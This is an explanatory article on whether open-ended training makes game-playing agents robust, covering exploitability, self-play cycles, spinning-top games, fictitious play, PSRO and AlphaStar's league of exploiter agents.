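# Open-ended learning and robustness in competitive multi-agent environments

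## What would it mean for open-ended learning to make an agent robust?

Open-ended learning is a way of training artificial agents in which the training process keeps changing its own tasks, opponents or objectives so that learning does not end. Multiplayer games are one of its main testing grounds. An agent that has learned to win one game against a few kinds of opponent often fails when the opponent, the map or the rules change. The hope is that an agent whose training kept changing will fail less often, which researchers usually describe as being more robust. "Robust" covers at least three different abilities, and an agent can have one without another.

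### Policies, opponents and equilibrium

Most of these agents come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. Training produces a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed. In rock-paper-scissors, "always play rock" is a policy, and so is "pick each move with probability one third".

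A co-player is any other player in the same game, whether rival, partner or both. A learning agent needs co-players to practise against, and the easiest one to obtain is the agent itself. Self-play means training an agent against current or past copies of itself.

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The winner of a round scores 1, the loser scores −1, and a tie gives both players 0. If both players instead lost a point for each tie, the game would be general-sum. Their interests would partly conflict and partly coincide, because they would still be rivals but would both want to avoid ties.

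The best response to an opponent is the policy that scores highest against it. For example, the best response to a player who always chooses rock is to always choose paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Rock-paper-scissors has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose uniformly at random.

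### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game these ideas yield a measure of how badly a policy can lose. The exploitability of a policy $\pi$ is what its best-responding opponent wins, less what that opponent would have won at equilibrium anyway. In slightly simplified notation from *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023):

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v^*$$

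Here $u(\pi', \pi)$ is the opponent's average score when it plays $\pi'$ against $\pi$, and $v^*$ is its score at a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors $v^*$ is 0, so only the first term contributes.

If the agent always plays rock, an opponent can play paper and win every round, so the agent's exploitability is 1. If the agent instead plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average score of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Always playing rock averages 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and always playing scissors averages 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. No mixture of the three can beat the best of them, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25. If the agent plays all three equally often, every opponent strategy averages 0, so the agent's exploitability is 0.

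When the two players' positions differ, as when one moves first, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) measures exploitability by averaging the worst-case opponent's result over both positions. A pair of policies with zero exploitability is then a Nash equilibrium, and a player who uses it and plays each position half the time at least ties on average against any opponent. In large games nobody can compute the exact best response, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains, so researchers train an opponent against the agent and measure how much it wins.

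The measure does not reward winning. Uniform play averages zero against "always rock", although paper would win a point every round. The measure is also suited to zero-sum games, where the opponent who earns the most for itself hurts the agent most. With the fine for ties, those could be different opponents, since a player trying to hurt the agent might accept fines so that the agent is fined too.

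### Three senses of robustness

*Average-case robustness* means good results across many held-out opponents or tasks, which are used only for testing and not for training. *Worst-case robustness* means good results even against an opponent built to beat the agent. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is formally expressed as low exploitability. *Adaptation during play* means the agent changes its behaviour within a match in response to the other player's actions.

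A benchmark built on repeated rock-paper-scissors shows how far apart these can lie. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, collected 43 programs from two competitions of the early 2000s and had them play matches of 1,000 rounds. They recorded each player's average score against the whole collection, and also the most that any single program won from it. Four of the results, in points per match:

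| Player | Average score against the 43 programs | Most that any one program won from it |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −610.20 | 1,000.00 |
| Uniform random | 0.00 | 9.31 |
| PhasenBott | 232.25 | 111.71 |
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 |

Uniform play has only worst-case robustness. Its true exploitability is zero (the 9.31 comes from taking the maximum of noisy averages and from random number generators that are deterministic), but it beats no opponent, not even the program that always plays rock. PhasenBott switches to whichever of a fixed set of policies is currently most profitable. It adapts and does very well on average, but one rival in the collection takes more than 100 points a match from it. A policy can also do well on average without adapting. "Always paper" would score very well against opponents who favour rock, but it would lose to one that played scissors.

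Greenberg, which won the second competition, keeps many predictors of the opponent's next move, derives counter-moves from each, and plays by whichever has worked best so far. It seems both strong on average and hard to exploit, but its 3.65 in the last column is only the most that any of 42 rivals won from it, and none of them was written to beat it. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning agents against each program separately, the best of those learners took 420 points a match on average, compared with 316 for the best program in the collection. The figures in the table are therefore closer to a lower bound on what a program can lose than to its worst case. Greenberg may also be exploitable because an agent must predict the other player to win this game, and a rule that predicts from past moves can itself become predictable to an opponent who has worked it out. Lanctot and colleagues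 conclude that neither average return nor resistance to exploitation is generally sufficient alone, and that a good agent needs both.

SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, separates detecting a novelty, such as a rule change, from characterising it and adapting to it. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) deliberately leaves out adaptation. It scores fixed strategies by the average change in their win ratio, or their share of the money, after the game changes. A strategy can perform as well as before without any means of detecting the change. This is a kind of robustness, but it doesn't ensure that the strategy will withstand the next change.

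### How the thesis arose, and what it claims

In the second half of the 2010s, agents trained by reinforcement learning reached the level of top human professionals at Go and at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. They had not trained against the people they played, so they could cope with unfamiliar opponents, but only in their own game. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) notes this limit in the company's own AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go but had to train separately on each. The accompanying paper, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), adds that the layout and opponents might vary between training and testing while the agent's goal stayed the same, and that departing from this setup could cause "catastrophic failure".

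Their alternative was XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that can generate billions of tasks, each combining a game, a place and a set of co-players. They wanted an agent there to fail catastrophically on as few tasks as possible, be competent on as many as possible, and have broad ability rather than narrow competency. The thesis of open-ended learning, as it concerns robustness, is that training that keeps generating new opponents, settings and goals will produce agents that meet these aims better than training on a fixed set would.

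Stooke and colleagues compared agents by the spread of their scores, from each agent's worst game up to its median one. They ranked one agent above another only if it did at least as well at every point of that range and strictly better somewhere. They avoided a plain average because it gives too much weight to tasks with large rewards and hides failures confined to a small part of the task space. They also avoided using the worst case alone to guide training, because a single impossible task would keep every agent's worst score at zero and hide any progress on other tasks.

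This is average-case robustness with special attention to the bad end of the range. None of the three aims covers an opponent trained against the finished agent, so an agent could satisfy all of them and still lose to such an opponent. Other advocates ask for more. Samvelyan (2025), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, argues that training on a fixed set of challenges hits a "learning wall" once the agent has absorbed them, and that open-ended training makes agents resilient to unseen tasks and new agents. On this account, a robust agent in a two-player zero-sum game should perform well against any opponent in any variation of the environment. Taken literally, that is worst-case robustness over a whole family of games.

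### Open-endedness without robustness

Could robustness simply follow from what "open-ended" means? The formal definitions suggest not. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) requires only that a process never stop producing things that are new to some observer. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, tighten this. Let a system produce a series of artifacts, for instance the successive policies of an agent in training, and let $\ell(t,T)$ be an observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The series is novel if something harder to predict always lies further ahead:

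$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The system's output is learnable if seeing more of the series always lowers the observer's expected loss, so that $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$ whenever $t < t' < T$. A system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable. A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because the observer has nothing more to learn after learning the statistics of the noise.

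AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, meets the definition of open-endedness because its policies kept surprising expert players, who could improve by studying them. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended but narrow. Self-play within a single game can therefore satisfy the definition and still produce the kind of specialist that XLand's designers wanted to avoid.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that novelty and learnability do not show that an agent is getting any better. They start from the reward and ask how much the agent must know about its environment to earn it. For a level of expected reward $\rho$, an unknown environment $\theta$ and an action $A$, they define

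$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} I(\theta; A)$$

where $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the action's average reward and $I$ measures how much information the choice of action carries about the environment. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward in such a way that this quantity, averaged over time, grows in proportion to time. Zhu and Van Roy work with bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions of unknown average reward, and they prove that no bandit with a finite number of actions qualifies. Rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a fixed but unknown mix of moves is such a bandit. There are three actions, so picking out the best one never takes more than about 1.6 bits, however long the match goes on.

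This definition ties open-endedness to improvement only in one environment's reward. It does not cover an opponent who changes policy to exploit the agent. We therefore need experiments to find out whether open-ended training makes agents robust.

### What would count as evidence

The basic experiment compares two agents with the same network and the same amount of computation. One trains on a fixed set of opponents and tasks, and the other trains under a process that keeps changing them. If open-ended learning improves average-case robustness, the second agent should do better on held-out tests. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on what the testers hold out. A new map usually leaves the controls and rules unchanged, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, whereas a new mode of the same game can change the rewards or the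 opponents. An entirely new game is a harder test, though success may still rely on familiar skills such as navigation.

Held-out opponents can likewise differ more or less from the ones an agent trained against. In the rock-paper-scissors benchmark, a learning agent that trained against all 43 programs won about 220 points a match. When Lanctot and colleagues trained it on 33 of the programs and tested it on the other ten, it won between 120 and 130 points a match. Much of what it had learned carried over, but the ten came from the same competitions as the 33 and shared some of their patterns of play, so the result is weak evidence about opponents of a different kind.

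Worst-case robustness needs a separate test, in which the experimenter freezes both agents and trains a new opponent against each with equal effort. The result supports the thesis if the open-ended agent's opponent wins less often or takes much longer to learn to win. If that opponent wins just as easily, the thesis fails for worst-case robustness, however high the agent's average score on thousands of held-out tasks. Evidence of adaptation would be a score that rises during a match against an unfamiliar player, without a matching rise in how much a deceptive player can gain by exploiting the agent.

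A gain also has to hold when the method is compared with a well-tuned alternative. Rudolph and colleagues made 7,000 training runs on five games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Specialised algorithms, including some that train against a growing collection of past policies, failed to outperform general-purpose ones in self-play. They suspect that earlier studies had tuned the general-purpose ones badly. Each agent was trained on a single fixed game, so the finding doesn't count against broad training across many games, but a badly tuned baseline could easily make an open-ended method look better than it is.

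Breadth can also come from sources other than open-ended learning. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained one model to imitate human players from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games, with no process generating new opponents or goals. On games it had not seen, its task success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. An open-ended agent's success on unfamiliar games therefore only partly supports the thesis until someone shows that this simpler kind of training would not have done as well.

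## Why can an agent that beats itself lose to a stranger?

In self-play, an agent always faces an opponent of its own strength. If each new version beats the one before, that shows the agent is getting better only where winning is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. In a cyclic (or non-transitive) game, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, so a win over an earlier version is poor evidence of how the agent will do against other opponents.

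### How self-play goes round in circles

Suppose training starts from "always rock" and at each step replaces the current policy with its best response. The policy changes to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each new policy beats its predecessor in every round and loses every round to its successor. The average score against the three moves stays at 0, and exploitability stays at 1, the worst possible value. If training stops at paper, the agent beats its last opponent in every round but loses every round to a stranger who plays scissors.

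Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace the failure to an assumption behind self-play, that a policy which beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. The assumption is safe in what they call a transitive game, where every policy $\mathbf{v}$ has a rating $f(\mathbf{v})$ and its score against $\mathbf{w}$ is the difference between their ratings:

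$$\phi(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{w}) = f(\mathbf{v}) - f(\mathbf{w})$$

In a transitive game, anything that improves an agent against one opponent improves it equally against all of them. Chess and Go are close enough to transitive for self-play to have worked very well. Self-play also has an advantage in these games over training against a fixed opponent, because an agent that already beats a weaker opponent nearly every time gets almost no signal about how to improve.

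A neural network changes by small steps instead of leaping from rock to paper, but small steps can circle too. In the disc game, which Balduzzi and colleagues use as an example, each policy is a point in a disc (here of radius 1), and the score is

$$\phi(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{w}) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$$

A policy beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise. The centre ties with every policy. When an agent plays a copy of itself, it improves fastest by moving at right angles to the line joining it to the centre, so each training step moves it slightly clockwise. Because the step is straight, it also takes the agent slightly further from the centre, and in this game exploitability equals distance from the centre. Self-play can therefore start beside the one policy that nobody can exploit and move to the rim, where policies are most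 exploitable, even though each new version beats the last.

### Separating skill from cycles

Most games are neither purely transitive nor purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any two-player zero-sum game in which both sides choose from the same policies splits into one part of each kind. Let $A_{ij}$ be the average score of policy $i$ against policy $j$ in a table of $n$ policies. A policy's rating is its average over the whole table, including the tie with itself. Rating differences give the transitive part, and the remainder $C$ is the cyclic part:

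$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} A_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + C_{ij}$$

Every row of $C$ sums to zero, so in the cyclic part a policy's gains against some opponents cancel its losses to others.

As an example, add to rock, paper and scissors a fourth policy that loses to all three. With the rows and columns in that order, the split is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & 0 & -1 & 1\\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 1\\ -1 & -1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1\\ -1 & -1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 0 & -1 & 0\\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

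Rock's rating is (0 − 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1/4. Paper and scissors also get 1/4, and the fourth policy gets −3/4. The ratings correctly predict that rock beats the fourth policy by 1/4 − (−3/4) = 1. But they predict a tie between rock and paper, although rock loses every round. The last matrix contains the whole cycle and accounts for half of the game, measured by the sum of squared entries. A league table of these four policies would show three equal leaders and one policy below them, but it would not show that each leader has an opponent that always beats it.

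However, a non-zero remainder does not prove that the players' results contain a cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, point out that players can have a strict order even when the margins between them are not additive. Suppose A beats both B and C by 0.1, and B beats C by 1. B still gets the highest rating (0.30 against 0.07 for A), and the remainder contains a cycle of size 1/3 even though the match results contain none.

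### The case for improving a whole population

Asking which policy is best makes little sense in a purely cyclic game, since every policy's wins come with matching losses. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore propose improving the population, the set of policies that a training process keeps. They compare two populations by the average score when each plays its best random mixture of members.

The self-play sequence in rock-paper-scissors looks different by this measure if the process keeps its old policies:

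| Policies kept | Best mixture | Worst average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock only | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | 0 |

The same three training steps that did not improve a single agent produce a population that no opponent can exploit. More generally, if one population can reproduce every mixture available to another, it does at least as well as the other against any third population.

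Balduzzi and colleagues want a population to offer more than unexploitable play, which a single network can achieve by randomising uniformly. If players could always force a tie, finding an equilibrium would be trivial, but there might still be many strategies and counter-strategies worth knowing. A population that contains them has a good reply to a weak opponent as well as a safe strategy. To choose the right reply, an agent must still recognise its opponent and adapt during play.

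They tested the idea on Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas and the player who wins more areas wins the game. The final agent from self-play did worse than the populations built by each of three other algorithms. The full set of agents that self-play produced along the way slightly outperformed two of the three. In a second allocation game, keeping the old agents narrowed the gap, but self-play still came last.

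Cycling alone does not prove that training needs a population of opponents, because restraining self-play can also stop it. Rudolph and colleagues penalised the agent for moving away from a reference policy, such as uniform play, and limited the size of each update. When well tuned, their self-play did at least as well as methods that train against past policies. In the disc game, a pull towards the centre combined with small enough steps turns the outward spiral into an inward one. The centre is the equilibrium in that game, but in most games the reference policy is not the equilibrium, so a constant pull towards it leaves the agent somewhat away from the equilibrium.

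### The spinning top

If training does use a population, the compute it needs depends on how many policies it has to keep. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest that this number falls as skill rises in the games people enjoy playing. Such games reward practice, so they have a strong transitive part, and they allow many styles, so players of similar skill can form cycles. They picture the policies of such a game as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling at that level. The top is widest in the middle because there are many ways to play at a mediocre level, and narrow at the ends because there are few ways to play almost perfectly or to lose to everyone.

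*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) proves that some games contain long cycles of policies, in which each policy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, two players use their early moves to signal identity numbers, look up which of them is supposed to win, and then play to produce that result. If each player can send $n$ bits before the outcome is settled, then for any pattern of wins and losses among $2^n$ policies, some set of policies produces it. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle at least $2^{1000}$ policies long. But these policies lose games on purpose, and the proof does not establish how large the cycles are at each level of skill. One reviewer made this objection in NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper, adding that almost any game with successive moves would have such cycles.

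The evidence for the narrow top therefore comes from measurement. Czarnecki and colleagues compute a Nash equilibrium of a table of policies, group all the policies it uses, remove them, and repeat with the rest. In the four-policy example, the first group is rock, paper and scissors, and the second is the policy that loses to them. The size of each group measures the width of the spinning top at that level. They applied the method to eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, using search programs of varying depth, some of which tried to lose. They also applied it to 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. In all nine cases the groups were largest at middling skill. In Blotto, however, the groups kept growing as play improved, and a three-card form of poker behaved in much the same way. A predictable player is easy to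 exploit in both games, so strong play has to mix many policies.

How the researchers chose the policies may explain part of the bulge. The same reviewer asked whether a table of random results would also show a bulge, since most policies would then beat about half of the others. Czarnecki and colleagues generated artificial games from random skill levels plus random effects for each pairing, and these also looked like spinning tops, because most policies in them had middling skill. They concede that the AlphaStar result describes the agents its training produced and not necessarily StarCraft II. AlphaStar's earliest agents look as if they were trying to lose only because every later agent trained to beat them.

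Human games give some independent support. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) analysed more than a billion online games and found the most cycling at ratings between 1300 and 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same mid-level peak for Xiangqi (Chinese chess). Bertrand and colleagues found that results between strong chess players fitted a fully transitive pattern once the analysis was limited to pairs who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft II tournament results fitted less well, even at 200 meetings.

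In the chess study, Sanjaya and colleagues treated each band of ratings as one policy, which averages away differences of style between equally rated players. Where players from two bands had never met, they filled the gap with a prediction from the ratings, and such predictions are always transitive. These gaps are most likely at the extremes, where there are the fewest players, so some of the narrowing may come from the method.

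### How large a population has to be

Czarnecki and colleagues derive a sufficient population size for an idealised game. The game's policies fall into layers. Each policy beats every policy in the layers below it, so cycles occur only within a layer. From top to bottom, the layers get larger and then smaller. Training keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a new policy that beats all the members.

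Let $L_k$ be the highest layer that any member has reached. If that layer is above the widest one, training reaches the top provided that

$$|\text{population}| \ge |L_k|$$

If the whole population is still below the widest layer, it needs to be at least as large as that layer. A policy that beats every member cannot come from below $L_k$, because it would lose to the member already in $L_k$. It must come either from a higher layer, which is progress, or from $L_k$ itself. If new policies keep coming from $L_k$, the population eventually contains the entire layer, and then only a policy from a higher layer can beat every member.

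This argument depends on a sensible rule for discarding policies. Czarnecki and colleagues discarded the oldest in their experiments. A process that always discarded its newest member could cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever, no matter how many weaker policies it also kept.

The other assumptions are harder to meet. Training must always find a policy that beats the whole population if one exists, and the game must divide into clean layers, which real games do not. The guarantee is weaker for groups found by repeated equilibria. A policy that beats every member of a complete group belongs to a stronger group, but as Sanjaya and colleagues note, this does not ensure that the next population will cover the next group. The required population size is also impractical to work out in advance, because finding the widest layer means searching the whole game tree, which would be enough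 to solve the game.

In simulations on their tables of policies, Czarnecki and colleagues found that small populations cycled, while those above a critical size reached the strongest policies in almost every real game. Sanjaya and colleagues found that 50 rating bands were enough for human chess. In both studies, the simulated learner picked its next policy from an existing list. Because a network has to discover each new policy, the figure of 50 is not an estimate of how many opponents a chess program needs.

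### Has a trained network reached the top?

These results give good reason to expect varied opponents to help. They also suggest that an agent needs less variety if it starts by imitating skilled humans or with a strong search method, because it begins higher up the spinning top. It is much harder to tell whether a particular network has climbed past the wide part.

An agent can lose to a stranger even if its past versions form an orderly ranking. In the disc game, any agents that lie along a short arc have a perfect ranking, in which each one beats all those anticlockwise of it. Someone who watched self-play over that arc would see steady improvement and no cycles, even though the game is entirely cyclic. A policy a quarter-turn further clockwise would beat every agent in the ranking.

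*The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) shows that a population of similar agents looks increasingly transitive as the agents become more alike, provided that small changes to an agent change its scores smoothly. When the spread of the population halves, the ratio of cyclic to transitive competition falls to about a quarter of its previous value. The exception is a population gathered around an equilibrium in the interior of the policy space, where cycles can persist however similar the agents are. A lack of cycles among a network's recent versions may therefore mean only that the versions are similar.

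Balduzzi and colleagues also warn about discarding policies that seem obsolete. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better and have no reason to keep rock until scissors appeared. Cebra and Strang point to opponents that defeat superhuman Go programs but lose to human amateurs, even though Go long looked like one of the most transitive games.

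## Does training against many opponents make an agent harder to beat?

When a training process keeps old policies, its designer must choose how often the agent faces each one. If the agent always faces the latest policy, the cycles of self-play return. Fictitious play and Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) are two standard ways to choose the mixture. In two-player zero-sum games, both have versions that provably converge to zero exploitability. However, convergence can be very slow, and a neural network seldom finds an exact best response, so researchers need experiments to measure how much a varied population helps in practice.

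### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. The algorithm keeps every policy it has produced in a population. At each step, it finds a best response to the average of these policies and adds it to the population. To play the average, an agent picks one past policy uniformly at random at the start of a match and follows it to the end.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors population starts with "always rock" and repeatedly adds a best response to an even mixture of all its members. It first adds paper. Against half rock and half paper, the best response is paper again, which averages 1/2 a point while scissors averages 0. The mixture is then one third rock and two thirds paper, and paper and scissors do equally well against it. If the algorithm picks scissors, the mixture's exploitability will have fallen from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and then 1/4. In plain self-play, where each new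 agent is a best response to only the previous one, exploitability stays at 1.

The guarantee covers only the average of the past policies. The latest policy may still be "always scissors", and any opponent who knows this can win every time by playing rock. A developer must therefore either store all the past networks or train another network to imitate their average. Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP), a 2016 version of fictitious play for deep reinforcement learning, takes the second approach.

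### Policy-Space Response Oracles

Fictitious play gives every past policy the same weight, however weak it is. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PSRO, which works out the weights from match results:

1. Start each player's population with a single policy that acts at random.
2. Play the policies against each other many times and record the average scores in a table.
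3. Compute from the table a mixture for each player, meaning how often to use each policy.
4. Train a new network for each player by reinforcement learning. Before each match, draw its opponent from the other player's mixture.
5. Add the new networks to the populations, fill in the missing scores, and go back to step 3.

The opponents in step 4 stay frozen, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem and any reinforcement learning method will do.

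Depending on how step 3 weights the policies, PSRO can become one of several older algorithms. Equal weights give fictitious play. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the endless sequence of rock, paper and scissors. Using a Nash equilibrium of the table gives the double oracle algorithm of 2003. In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle needs only three policies. Once the population holds rock and paper, their equilibrium is paper alone, and the best response to paper is scissors. With all three policies, the equilibrium is an equal mixture, which no policy beats.

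With exact best responses, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game. If neither player can gain by switching to a best response, the current mixtures are an equilibrium. Otherwise, at least one best response is new to the population, which can grow only until it contains every policy in the game.

This argument is weaker when a network only approximates the best response, because a failure to find an exploit can be mistaken for proof that none exists. Games with more than two players or general-sum rewards can also have several equilibria, and the new policies may overfit to one of them. Lanctot and colleagues point out that, even in zero-sum games, policies that respond only to equilibrium play learn nothing about situations that equilibrium play never reaches. They therefore gave every policy in the population a minimum probability of appearing as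 an opponent.

"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" compared PSRO with NFSP on Leduc poker, a game with six cards and two rounds of betting. PSRO and a faster parallel version of it won more against a set of fixed poker programs, but NFSP ended up less exploitable. The paper suggests that PSRO's policies had learned to recognise weak opponents' flaws and respond to them within a match, while NFSP had learned a more accurate mixture of actions at each decision.

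In another test, two agents moved around a small map and scored points by tagging each other with light beams. When agents that had each learned alongside a single co-player were paired with agents from a separate training run, their combined score fell by 34% on one map and by 72% on a larger one. For agents trained with the parallel version of PSRO, the drops were 5.5% and 15%. These agents therefore coped better with unfamiliar co-players, but a score that combines both players' points can't show whether they were harder to beat.

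### How large can the population have to grow?

PSRO's usual rules for computing the mixture use only matches between current members of the population. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on all such rules in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. For any such rule, starting policy and number $N$, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ policies in which PSRO, even with exact best responses, either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding all $N$ policies.

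The game itself need not be hard. If an equilibrium uses only $S$ of the policies, where $S$ is odd, such a game can be chosen so that a different rule needs at most

$$\min\{S+2,\ N-1\}$$

additions. With 100 policies and an equilibrium that uses three of them, that means at most 5 additions instead of 99. The faster rule needs to know payoffs from the whole game, however, which nobody has in a large one. These are games designed to defeat a particular rule, so the theorem doesn't say how PSRO will do in a typical game. It does rule out a general promise that a small population will be enough.

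Zhang and colleagues attribute the waste to how PSRO evaluates its mixtures. With rock and paper in the population, double oracle plays paper alone, which has an exploitability of 1, while the best mixture of the two has only 1/3. They define a population's exploitability as the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its members can achieve. Their algorithm, Global PSRO, trains several candidate policies each round, estimates the population's exploitability with each one added, and keeps the candidate that makes it lowest. It also adds a best response to the resulting mixture. In their experiments, it reached lower exploitability than earlier forms of PSRO for the same amount of play.

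### AlphaStar's league

The best-known population of this kind is the league that DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar for StarCraft II. In this real-time strategy game each player controls one of three races, sees only part of what the opponent is doing, and has around $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found that fictitious play wasted many matches on opponents that the agent already beat almost every time. They gave harder opponents more weight. Agent $A$ met a frozen opponent $B$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ with probability

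$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C\in\mathcal{C}} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p$$

With $p=2$, each opponent's weight is the square of the fraction of matches the agent doesn't win against it. If the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, and it plays about 1%, 23% and 76% of its matches against them. An agent that faced all past policies equally often could keep losing to one rare strategy with little effect on its average win rate. With this weighting, it would spend much of its training on that strategy until it learned to beat it.

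The league also contained agents meant to find weaknesses. DeepMind (2019) compared them to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everyone.

| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Return to the starting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players, weighted by difficulty; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents that they can no longer beat | Never |
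| Main exploiters | 3 | Current main agents, or past versions of them while the exploiter is still too weak | Each time the league saves a copy |
| League exploiters | 6 | All past players, weighted by difficulty | 25% chance each time the league saves a copy |

The starting network was trained to imitate human games. Main exploiters were trained to find flaws in the current main agents, while league exploiters were trained to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. Exploiters did not need to be robust. Over 44 days the league produced almost 900 players, and the final main agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

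Vinyals and colleagues tested the league's components in shorter runs on one map with one race. They rated the main agents by Elo and compared whole leagues by how well their best mixtures of players did.

| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1824 | 62% |

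On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 284 points means winning about 84% of matches. Exploiters therefore seem to have helped a great deal, both on average and against the best counter-strategies in the rival leagues. But exploiters are additional learners, so some of the gain may come from more computation unless the smaller leagues received extra training to compensate.

Adding past opponents without exploiters improved strength much less. Plain self-play reached an Elo of 1519, compared with 1540 when training was split evenly between self-play and past opponents weighted by difficulty. Training only against past policies with equal weights reached 1143. Including past opponents did stop agents from forgetting how to beat earlier versions. The lowest win rate against any earlier version averaged 46% for plain self-play and about 70% for the methods that included past opponents.

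Human data mattered even more than the choice of opponents. Without it, Elo fell to 149. A new agent is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps needed to build flying units and use them well, which is why much of the league's strategic variety originated in human data.

The evidence for worst-case robustness is indirect. Main exploiters repeatedly restarted from the imitation network and trained specifically against the main agents, yet they did worse as training went on. This resembles a test with newly trained adversaries, although the main agents were also still learning and each exploiter had a limited number of steps. The matches against people were anonymous, so opponents could not study AlphaStar and plan for a rematch. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. A later paper, *A Robust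 and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, gave exploiters specific goals and found that they spotted weaknesses much better than AlphaStar's exploiters did, so the original league may have missed some.

### Evolving programs in Core War

A population can also consist of computer programs. In Core War, a game from 1984, two or more short programs called warriors share a computer's memory and compete to crash one another and be the last one running. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), the warriors were written and modified by GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from April 2025. Larger models did not do significantly better in preliminary trials.

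The search for each warrior used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates into categories by behaviour and lets them compete only within their category. The categories were based on how many parallel threads a warrior starts and how much of the memory it uses. When the researchers removed the categories and kept only a single best candidate, the search produced weaker warriors.

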